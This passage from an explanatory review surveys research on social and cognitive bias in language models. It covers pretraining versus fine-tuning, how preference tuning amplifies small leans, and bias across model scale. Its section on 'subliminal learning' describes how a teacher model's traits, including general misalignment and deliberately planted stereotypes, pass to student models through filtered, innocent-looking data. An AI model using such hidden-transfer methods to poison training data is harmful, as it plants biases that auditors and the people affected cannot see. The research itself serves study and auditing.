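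### Ten random seeds and 25 data recipes

If pretraining creates these associations, a different corpus or a different training run might produce fewer of them. Yahia and colleagues tested both possibilities on models that other researchers had trained. Ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models shared data and settings but had different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and data order. Another 25 models, each with about 1.2 billion parameters, had the same design but were trained on different data recipes. Some recipes used different web corpora, some left out a source such as Reddit or computer code, and others applied stricter quality filters.

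| What varied | CrowS-Pairs range | Standard deviation | StereoSet range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed (10 models) | 48.8–52.8% | 1.2 | 56.6–59.5% | 0.8 |
| Data recipe (25 models) | 52.0–59.8% | 1.8 | 59.4–63.7% | 1.1 |

Changing the data produced only a little more variation than changing the seed. The team used models that others had trained and tested each recipe with only one seed, so some of the differences between recipes must be due to chance. If the larger models vary by chance as much as the small ones, chance accounts for about half of the variance between recipes on each test.

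Most single changes to the data had small or inconsistent effects. Leaving out Reddit changed the overall scores by less than a point. It brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top 10% of documents, ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

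Training on only the 3% of a web corpus that a classifier rated most educational gave a CrowS-Pairs score of 52.0%, compared with 59.2% for the unfiltered corpus. That 7-point gap is too large to be explained by the random seed. On StereoSet, the same filter lowered the score by only 2 points, which could easily be chance.

Choosing a random seed that happens to score well doesn't help either. The seed that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the seeds' rankings kept changing during training.

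### Do base and fine-tuned models store stereotypes in the same way?

A fine-tuned model could have the same stereotype score as its base model but through different internal mechanisms. To test this, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. They measured the model's preference as the average difference in log-probability per token between the stereotyped sentence and its opposite. For gender in OLMo 2 before fine-tuning, the preference was 0.241, which means that tokens in the stereotyped sentence were on average about 27% more probable than those in its opposite.

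The method has three steps:

1. Run the sentences normally and record the activity at every layer. The preference is 0.241.
2. Add random noise to the word that names the group, such as "girl". The preference falls to 0.145, so the noise removes 0.096.
3. Keep the noise but restore the original activity at one word and one layer. Restoring the group word at the first layer brings the preference back to about 0.212, or 70% of what the noise removed.

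The team then restored the activity in small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 using a recording from the other model, putting base-model activity into the fine-tuned model and vice versa. At the group word in the first layer, the share of the preference restored by the other model's activity was within 2.4 percentage points of the share restored by the model's own. Yahia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning keeps the representations of bias that pretraining created.

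This result is less surprising than it sounds, because fine-tuning had hardly changed the parameters. The team compared matching tables of parameters from before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The typical value was 0.987 for Llama 3.2, 0.995 for OLMo 2 and 0.9999 for Qwen2.5. Activity from two models this similar should be largely interchangeable, especially at the first layer. But these small changes also turn a program that continues text into one that holds a conversation, so models that are similar internally can still behave differently.

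### Does debiasing have to happen during pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues argue that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining and cannot rely on fine-tuning. Their data support the narrower claim that ordinary fine-tuning does not remove stereotyped associations from small open models. The developers of these models were mainly trying to make them helpful and accurate. Fine-tuning a model specifically to reduce stereotypes would be a better test of whether fine-tuning can do so.

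The results also don't show that changing the pretraining data would reduce bias. The study's only evidence on this comes from the 25 recipes, most of which left the overall pattern of bias much the same. But none of the recipes was designed to balance how the text portrays groups, and a corpus built for that purpose might do better. The early appearance of a bias doesn't show which stage is best for removing it either, since a model also learns most of its grammar early and fine-tuning can still change how it writes.

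The larger problem is that sentence probabilities don't show what a chatbot will do. A model may assign a higher probability to "lazy" than to "diligent" after "Italy is known for being full of" and still object when a user asks whether Italians are lazy. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-answering test, but its results were unreliable because the smaller models tended to pick particular answer letters.

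### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A more direct way to separate the two stages is to fine-tune different base models on the same data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this to study 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. Only a few, such as stereotyping, are social biases.

Each test compares a neutral question with one that contains a misleading cue. In the anchoring test, the neutral version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the cue had the effect it usually has on people.

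The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and the two sets of example answers their developers had used for supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on each set three times, with a different random seed each time. Then they tested whether bias scores were more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same fine-tuning data.

Sharing a base model mattered more than sharing fine-tuning data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where the maximum is 1, grouping the models by base scored 0.10, grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.03, and random groups scored 0.01. Models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral followed the same pattern. The result is consistent but not strong, since even a score of 0.10 means that the groups overlap heavily.

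The scores before and after the developers' original fine-tuning complicate the conclusion that these biases come from pretraining:

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

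(Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic.)

The base versions of OLMo and T5 showed almost no bias, and large biases appeared only after fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. They note that scores stayed negative for most versions of OLMo and positive for most versions of T5, even after training on the other model's data.

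But OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, which could affect how they respond to fine-tuning. To save computing power, the researchers used a lighter method of fine-tuning and only a small fraction of T5's original examples, so their results may understate the effects of fine-tuning. They did not test preference tuning.

### Covert bias after preference tuning

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did test preference tuning. They measured covert bias, which appears when a text only hints at a person's group. The model reads a tweet in African American English or a version with the same meaning in standard American English, and then completes a sentence about the writer. For each personality trait t, the association score is the average of:

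log [ p(t | African American English) / p(t | standard English) ]

A positive score means the model links the trait more strongly with the dialect. To measure overt bias, the researchers used the same formula but named the racial group instead of quoting a tweet.

In one study, researchers tuned Llama 3 8B with three methods, mostly using Anthropic's public set of judgements about which answers are more helpful and harmless. Before tuning, the model linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. This covert pattern was much the same after tuning, whichever method they used, while overt bias changed more. Tuning for three times as long, using other preference sets and starting from Mistral instead of Llama didn't alter the covert pattern much either.

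Barnhart and colleagues also tried preference data that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English. This shifted the scores towards the dialect without changing the overall pattern. When they ran supervised fine-tuning first, preference tuning changed the associations even less.

Barnhart and colleagues' own tuning was light compared with what companies do, so they also examined Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's finished chat model. Its scores varied less between favourable and unfavourable traits, but it associated the vast majority of traits with standard English. The researchers interpret this as a new bias. It could also mean that the model assigns a lower probability to any one-word description after a tweet in dialect, which would be a difference in language processing more than in attitude.

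These findings agree with those of Yahia and colleagues and have a similar limit. The preference data rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and probably very few of the comparisons depended on how a model judges people who write in dialect.

### Who writes and rates the examples?

The people and models that supply fine-tuning examples can affect a chatbot's answers directly, but much less is known about them than about web text. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that little is known about who rated the answers in most reward-model datasets, apart from limited documentation for the open ones. Often the raters aren't people. Models also wrote most of Olmo 3's fine-tuning answers, as described earlier. The content can be slanted too. In one of OLMo 2's fine-tuning sets, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by nearly 12 to 1.

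Researchers can see the result of all these judgements by testing reward models directly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys and recorded the score each gave to every possible answer. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey, and measured how close these were to the real answers of 60 groups of people.

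The rankings of groups by how closely they matched each reward model were largely similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education. This is unexpected because other studies have often found that chatbots lean left.

The method could produce such a result by accident, because a reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score looks like a population split evenly between the options. It will therefore seem closest to whichever groups are most divided, even if it has learned no preference among the answers. Elle also found stereotypes in the reward models, but these differed between models.

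The evidence is clearer for preferences about style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model compares two explanations of why leaves change colour. The model gives a higher score to the longer explanation, which uses bold type and includes an invented "autumn hormone", than to the short, correct one.

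The reward model FsfairX picked the better answer 95% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 78% of the time when it was shorter. When Shinoda and colleagues used its scores to choose training examples for Llama 3 8B, the average length of Llama's answers rose by 20%. A much larger reward model was almost equally accurate whether the better answer was longer or shorter, so this length bias is avoidable.

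Although length is not a social bias, the example shows that a reward model can favour something its developers never meant to reward, and that the preference then spreads to the chatbot. The scores for the two leaf answers also differed by only 0.016, which under the usual formula for reward models means a 50.4% chance that the false answer is better. If developers label the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one, as Shinoda and colleagues did when they built their training data, that near-tie becomes a definite preference.

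### Comparing base and fine-tuned chatbots

In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models for a lean towards the kinder, safer or more socially approved answer, which fine-tuning might be expected to produce. They asked models to answer 406 survey questions as if they were particular people, and compared the results with real human answers. Most questions came from three large surveys, including the World Values Survey.

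The lean was small on average, at 0.027 on the study's main scale, where 0 matches the human answers. It was larger for questions about harm (0.066) and for those where one answer looks more respectable (0.059), and close to zero for emotional softening. The text describes 18 models, although the main table lists 23. All 23 leaned towards the more respectable-looking answer, and all but one, Grok 4.1 Fast, leaned towards avoiding harm.

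Li and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes. Fine-tuning increased the bias in four of them, most in the largest model, and slightly reduced it in the other. They conclude that the bias enters mainly after pretraining. This is plausible, but they tested only one family of models.

In a further experiment, the researchers told three models to play selfish people who tolerate harm. The models became less benevolent on some kinds of question, but on harm, helping others and respectability they never went below the human average. This is a serious flaw in a model that stands in for survey respondents. Whether it is a flaw in an assistant depends on how kind the assistant is meant to be, and many developers want one that is kinder than the average person.

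Fine-tuning can also push different families in opposite directions. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. They then calculated:

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

One study compared 11 base models with their chat versions. The chat version's skew was 6 to 16 points lower in all five Qwen pairs and 15 to 41 points higher in all four Llama pairs. Both models in a pair share the same pretraining, so the later training must have changed their bias, or at least how they answer the questions.

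Cho and Koshiyama calculate skew by adding the percentages a model gives for success and failure, then subtracting 100. A model that gives success 80% and failure 20% is optimistic but scores 0, while one that gives 60% to both scores +20. A positive skew therefore means that the model rates whichever outcome the question mentions as too likely. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, which doesn't quite fit, but their study is still good evidence that fine-tuning can create or reverse a consistent lean.

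Base models are bad at answering questions, which weakens both comparisons. Two of the Llama base models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time, and one from Mistral did so only 11% of the time. Some of the apparent effect of fine-tuning may therefore come from a model learning to answer properly. Measuring the probabilities a model assigns to sentences avoids this problem but reveals less about how a chatbot behaves. Studies that use questions tend to attribute bias to fine-tuning, and those that use sentence probabilities tend to attribute it to pretraining.

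### How preference tuning can amplify a small lean

Raters don't need strong opinions to give a model a strong slant. Suppose they compare two answers, A and B, that are equally good except that A leans slightly one way, and 55% of raters prefer A. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that raters prefer A depends on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

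For this to equal 0.55, the gap must be ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

Preference tuning then raises the average reward but charges a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. The number β sets the size of the penalty. If q is the reference model's probability of giving A, the tuned model's probability p should maximise:

p r_A + (1−p) r_B − β [ p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) ]

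At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference, which gives:

p/(1−p) = q/(1−q) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

By the same reasoning, when there are more than two answers, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Direct preference optimization is designed to produce the same probabilities.

If both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds of A become e^2.007, or about 7.4 to 1. The tuned model gives A about 88% of the time, although only 55% of raters preferred it. The effect depends heavily on β:

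| β | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

When β is 1, the model reproduces the raters' split exactly. Anything lower turns a narrow majority into a larger one.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the 55% exactly and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. In practice developers often stop earlier, and they may rescale the rewards, which has the same effect as changing β. The calculation also assumes that A and B are the only possible answers and differ in just one respect. Real answers differ in many ways, so stronger preferences for accuracy or length may outweigh a slight political or social preference.

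The Bradley–Terry model also treats disagreement between people as if it were weak preference. If 55% of people firmly preferred one answer and 45% just as firmly preferred the other, tuning would still nearly eliminate the minority's answer.

The formula also suggests why stereotypes from pretraining can persist after fine-tuning. The model trained on the invented corpus earlier learned to refer to a nurse as "she" 86% of the time, or 6 times out of 7. If raters have no preference between "she" and "he", the reward gap is zero and the model stays at 86%. With β at 0.1, if 55% of raters prefer "he", the odds of "she" fall from 6 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1, and the model writes "she" only 45% of the time. If 55% prefer "she", the model writes "she" 98% of the time.

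Preference tuning may have left stereotypes in place in the studies above because few of the comparisons concerned them, not because it comes too late in training. Researchers could test this guess by tuning one base model on comparisons that do concern stereotypes, then measuring both its sentence probabilities and its decisions about people.

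## Can bias pass through training data that looks clean?

Models now write much of the text that developers use to fine-tune other models, including most of Olmo 3's fine-tuning answers. Filtering out objectionable text before training may not be enough to keep a model from inheriting a bias. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model with a certain trait can write data unrelated to that trait, and that a second model trained on the data can still acquire the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

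Most of the clear demonstrations involve favourite animals, and there is much less evidence that social and political bias passes through clean-looking data. Models can also inherit bias simply by learning from text that is openly, if slightly, slanted.

### Numbers from a model that loves owls

The teacher is the model that writes the data, and the student is the model that learns from it. In the main experiment, both started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues told the teacher that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an owl-loving teacher is given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and continues with 654, 823, 571. Cloud and colleagues discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers, fine-tuned the student on the rest without the owl instruction,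 and asked it to name its favourite animal.

These student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, according to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Preferences also passed through computer code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning. General misalignment, a tendency to behave in harmful ways developers don't want, also passed through, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

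Much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) counted how often a biased teacher started its answers with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In small Pythia models, these lists kept 40–92% of the original effect. A reader would see nothing odd in any one list, but the teacher used some numbers more often than an unbiased copy would. In four OLMo models, the lists kept only 5–36% of the effect, and earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of it. The order of the numbers seems to matter more in those models.

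### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, which has a simple version. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, or weights, and a small change t gives the teacher its trait. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about Jt, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to each parameter. The student then takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. With step size η, its parameters change by:

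s = η JᵀJt

Multiplying s and t entry by entry and adding the results shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

t·s = η tᵀJᵀJt = η |Jt|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore tends to pull it towards the parameters that make the teacher favour owls. If the two models start with different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer Jt and the argument fails.

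The argument covers only a small step, and it doesn't show how strongly the student will express the trait. It also doesn't quite fit the owl experiment, in which an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour but not its parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) helps explain that case. It found that the instruction works much like adding a concept direction to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar direction. Removing the direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers almost stopped the trait from passing on. For four of the 16 animals tested in one model, including rabbits and frogs, adding the direction did not make the model name the animal, and students did not acquire the preference either.

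Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points. Tang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, with many training runs on 160-million-parameter Pythia models:

| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
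| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

(The gain is the rise in the probability of the teacher's favourite animal, compared with a student trained on an unbiased model's numbers.)

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually tiny without them. There were exceptions, including a 61-point gain between models that shared neither property. However, the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

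How strongly a preference passes to the student also depends on the fine-tuning method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats. With ordinary fine-tuning, which can change all the parameters freely, a student named cats 3% of the time. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how the parameters can change, the figure was 87%. But ordinary fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly when Feng and colleagues used 500,000 lists, which is evidence against the claim in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is a product of LoRA.

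### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

Number lists are unusual training data. In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences instead, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. A teacher told to love one animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as a description of how microscopes work. Other teachers, told to love dolphins or eagles, paraphrased sentences attacking that animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures."

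Another model scored how faithfully each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the team discarded those scoring 0.95 or less out of 1. For the unrelated sentences, it also removed paraphrases containing words connected with the animal. It then fine-tuned students on 10,000 examples each and compared them with students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no instruction:

| Animal | Gain from unrelated text | Gain from hostile text |
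|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | – |

For dolphins and eagles, the meaning of the text made little difference. A second model checked the filtering and found few errors. Manual inspection of the paraphrases it flagged turned up nine in which a loving teacher had softened or reversed an attack. No human checked the rest, so the paraphrases may still differ slightly in meaning.

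The result for hostile text is less dramatic than it sounds, because hostile sentences from the neutral teacher did not make students like dolphins or eagles any less. Paraphrasing an insult evidently does little to change a model's preferences, so the hidden signal had little to counteract. Training a model to argue against dolphins might have a different result. The experiment also covered only one model, and the team tested hostile text only on the two animals that had shown strong effects.

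### From favourite animals to social bias

A love of dolphins is convenient to study because it is easy to measure and harmless. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that most research, including their own, covers simple preferences such as a favourite animal or religion. In some of their experiments, student models were trained on filtered answers to everyday requests, written by teacher models told to favour the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. The students picked up these preferences, but people and language models can often find traces of them in such answers, so the data were not entirely clean. Also, a model that names Reagan more often has not necessarily adopted conservative views on tax or abortion.

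More complex traits can also pass from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered unrelated requests, and a student model trained on those answers became better at counting letters.

The most direct evidence on social bias comes from *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which found that stereotypes about religion, race, gender and poverty can pass through text that filters accept as harmless. However, the researchers deliberately biased the teacher models. Text from an ordinary teacher model slightly reduced measured bias, and mathematical text passed on no meaningful bias. The main figures also use the highest bias each student model reached during training, which makes the effect look larger than an average would.

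A social stereotype can therefore spread this way, but nobody appears to have shown that the mild political or social lean of an ordinary chatbot spreads through text with no visible trace of it. Such a lean probably influences the teacher's writing much less than an instruction to think about dolphins all the time does.

### Learning openly from other models' output

A student model can learn its teacher's bias without any hidden signal if the teacher's text is visibly slanted. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls this bias inheritance. The student's biases may also be more extreme than the teacher's because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, models overproduce what is common in their training data and lose rarer perspectives.

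This can happen because of a common setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses words according to its own probabilities. At a lower temperature T, it favours likely words more heavily, raising the odds of one word over another to the power 1/T. The model in the earlier invented example wrote "she" for a nurse 86% of the time, or odds of 6 to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the odds would be about 13 to 1, or 93%. A new model that learned this text perfectly and wrote at the same temperature would produce "she" 97% of the time, and the next one 99%. If half of every new training set were human text that used "she" 86% of the time, the share in the models' own writing would stop rising at about 96.5%.

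In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied group bias over successive generations of training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions, had it write new ones, trained on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. Some runs kept training the same model, while others restarted each round from an earlier copy of it. In both kinds of run, they tested having the model continue the first 30 tokens of a real biography and having it imitate three real examples.

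To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. If it recognised 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, the gap for nurses would be 10 points. The overall score combines the squared gaps for all professions, so 0 means equal accuracy for men and women in every profession.

| Round | Same model, continued text | Same model, imitated examples | Restarted, continued text | Restarted, imitated examples |
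|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in three of the four settings. In the runs where one model kept learning from continued text, the gap widened in the expected directions for nurses and professors. In the fourth setting, the gap rose and then returned almost to its starting point, perhaps because the model was getting worse overall. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 25%, which is what guessing would give.

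Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before ordinary measures reveal a problem. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in every setting while general knowledge barely changed. But the gender stereotype score rose in two settings and fell in two. Training on the human biographies had also raised the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, so model-written text is not the only possible cause. A larger model trained on more varied text might behave differently.

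Political lean doesn't always grow either. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), Kovač, Perez and colleagues trained small models on tweets by US senators, with different proportions of left and right, and fed the models' own tweets back into the training data over many generations. Strong leans in either direction weakened. A mild left lean grew, while a mild right lean turned into a left one. These shifts all fit a drift towards one point slightly left of centre, possibly the models' own default. However, another language model judged the tweets, so the result depends on where that model places the centre. *Position* (2026) cites an experiment with a drift to the right, in which GPT-2, repeatedly retrained on balanced American news, came to favour right-leaning outlets.

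Fresh human text limits these changes. Kovač and colleagues varied the share of model-written tweets added in each generation. A share of one sixteenth caused almost no loss of quality or variety. Larger shares caused greater losses, which levelled off once the share reached about one half.

### What an auditor needs besides the text

Reading synthetic data or running a content classifier over it can catch open prejudice, but neither can rule out a trait carried by number frequencies or word choice. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where the data came from and testing the model that generated it may still work.

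A useful record of origin would include the model that wrote each example, the instructions it received and its base model. The base model matters because hidden transfer is strongest between closely related models. The models that wrote most of Olmo 3's fine-tuning answers came from other families, so hidden transfer from them should be weak, although Olmo 3 could still pick up their visible slants. Hidden transfer is a greater concern when a company uses a model to write training data for a new version of itself. Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to record where their data came from, but an entry marked only "synthetic" would leave out these details. Model-written pages collected from the web may have no record at all.

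Auditors can test the generating model for bias like any other, if they still have access to it. The tests need to be broad, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also shift on traits related to the teacher's. Even a thorough test of the teacher can't fully predict how much bias a student will pick up. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. Feng and colleagues report that the same data can be nearly harmless under one training method and strongly biasing under another.

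Developers therefore need to test the student too, ideally against a control trained on the same prompts with answers from a neutral teacher. This can reveal a bias even if nobody knows how it got in, but only if the testers ask about the right subject. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing methods for dealing with hidden traits require knowing the trait in advance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) offers a possible way around this by identifying acquired traits from the changes in a student's parameters, without using the training data. Outside auditors could use this method only if the developer gave them those parameters.

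## Do biases grow as models become more capable?

The evidence does not show that bias consistently grows or shrinks as models become more capable. Some hidden associations appear to strengthen with size, open prejudice and simple errors of judgement tend to weaken, and several biases show no clear trend. Most of the trends are small, and none of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Developers replace their models often, so an audit of one model soon goes out of date. The evidence does not justify waiting for better models to reduce bias, or assuming that each release needs closer checking than the last.

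### Why ability could push bias either way

A larger model fits its training text more closely. In the invented corpus used earlier, the best prediction near "nurse" gave "she" a probability of 86%. A weak model might give it 60%, and better training would move that figure towards 86% but no further. On this account, greater ability strengthens an association only until it matches the data. Yahia and colleagues saw a similar pattern during pretraining, when stereotype scores rose early and then levelled off.

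More capable models should also be able to infer which group a person belongs to from fainter clues. This matters because a model has to detect a dialect, for example, before it can treat the dialect's speakers worse. Even the older models that Gaebler and colleagues tested could infer people's groups from anonymised job applications.

But a more capable model also makes more use of the evidence it is given, so it should judge an applicant more by the CV and less by the name. Larger models also tend to follow instructions more reliably, including instructions to be fair. This could reduce bias in general, or only when a question obviously concerns race or gender.

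All of these effects can operate in one model, so the overall direction may depend on which bias a researcher measures and how.

### Size, skill, age and fine-tuning

"More capable" can mean that a model has more parameters, scores higher on benchmarks, came out later or had more fine-tuning. These usually change together. A company's newest large model often has better data and more fine-tuning than its old small one, so a difference in bias between the two could have several causes.

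*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Each model's resistance score is the share of its answers that did not show the bias. Qwen2.5 scored 0.694 with both 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. QwQ-32B, a related 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step, scored 0.800. In this comparison, extra training was associated with a clear improvement, but extra size was not.

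Fine-tuning can also affect bias differently in larger and smaller models, as it did with benevolence bias in Qwen2.5. The cleanest comparison is between models of different sizes with the same design, data and fine-tuning, but few studies include enough such models.

### Dialect prejudice: less open, more hidden

The best-known evidence that a social bias can grow with model size comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for covert bias against African American English, using the same kind of test as Barnhart and colleagues. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard American English counterpart began "I am so happy".

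The models linked the dialect with words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "ignorant". The newer models gave much more flattering answers when asked openly about African Americans. GPT-3.5's five strongest open associations were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic", while its five strongest hidden associations were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious".

The dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where a short text was the only evidence, models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for users of African American English and 22.8% for users of standard English.

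As models grew, they got better at predicting text in African American English and showed less open prejudice against African Americans, but more covert prejudice against speakers of the dialect. One possible reason is that a model has to recognise a dialect before it can apply a stereotype to it. The results for T5, a family of Google models, fit this explanation. T5 as a whole was the one exception to the pattern of harsher sentences, but Hofmann and colleagues traced this to one of its smaller versions, and the larger ones followed the pattern.

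Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Open stereotypes were weaker and more favourable in GPT-3.5, but covert ones did not change significantly. The researchers argue that developers know about open racism and remove it through filters and feedback, whereas nobody was checking for covert racism. Barnhart and colleagues later found a similar result in experiments with preference tuning.

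This was a careful study, but its models are now old. The models that differed only in size, with the same design and training data, were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, and none had more than about 3 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only two trained with human feedback, so their results don't isolate the effect of size. The trend may well continue in larger models, but these results don't establish that.

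### More consistent rankings of countries and politicians

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran a far larger test in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, with 1.9 billion data points from 16 open models. They put the names of politicians, countries and companies into thousands of sentences and asked models to label each sentence. In one sentence, a country announces an ambitious plan but its funding claims collapse when partners check them. The right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so any difference between a model's labels for the two versions comes from the name.

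The models favoured politicians of the left and centre over those of the right, and Western industrialised countries over the Global South. Sweden and Denmark scored highest, and North Korea scored lowest. Asking the models in Chinese or Russian made the biases smaller but didn't change their direction.

The average size of the bias was 0.105 in larger models and 0.076 in smaller ones. With so many data points, almost any difference would be statistically significant, so the effect size matters more. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.293. If the scores followed bell curves, a random score from a larger model would be higher than one from a smaller model about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

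| Comparison | Averages | Cohen's d | Chance that the first is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries v. Global South | 0.277 v. −0.053 | 1.939 | 91% |
| Larger v. smaller models | 0.105 v. 0.076 | 0.293 | 58% |
| Newer v. older Qwen of the same size | 0.217 v. 0.182 | 0.054 | 52% |

(The last two rows compare the size of the bias regardless of its direction.)

A country's region therefore mattered much more than the model's size, and the model's generation hardly mattered. Elbouanani and colleagues also report that instruction tuning reduces bias, but they give the same pair of averages for a separate claim about differences between languages, so the averages for at least one of these claims are probably wrong.

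The scoring method also affects what "larger bias" means. For each sentence, the researchers took a name's score, subtracted the average for all names and divided by the spread. If they did this separately for each model, as their formulas imply, the division removes the original size of the differences. Suppose that one country's name moves two models' scores on three sentences as follows:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Spread across all names | Bias score |
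|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −20 points | +20 points | −20 points | 20 points | −0.33 |
| Model B | −1 point | −1 point | −1 point | 1 point | −1.00 |

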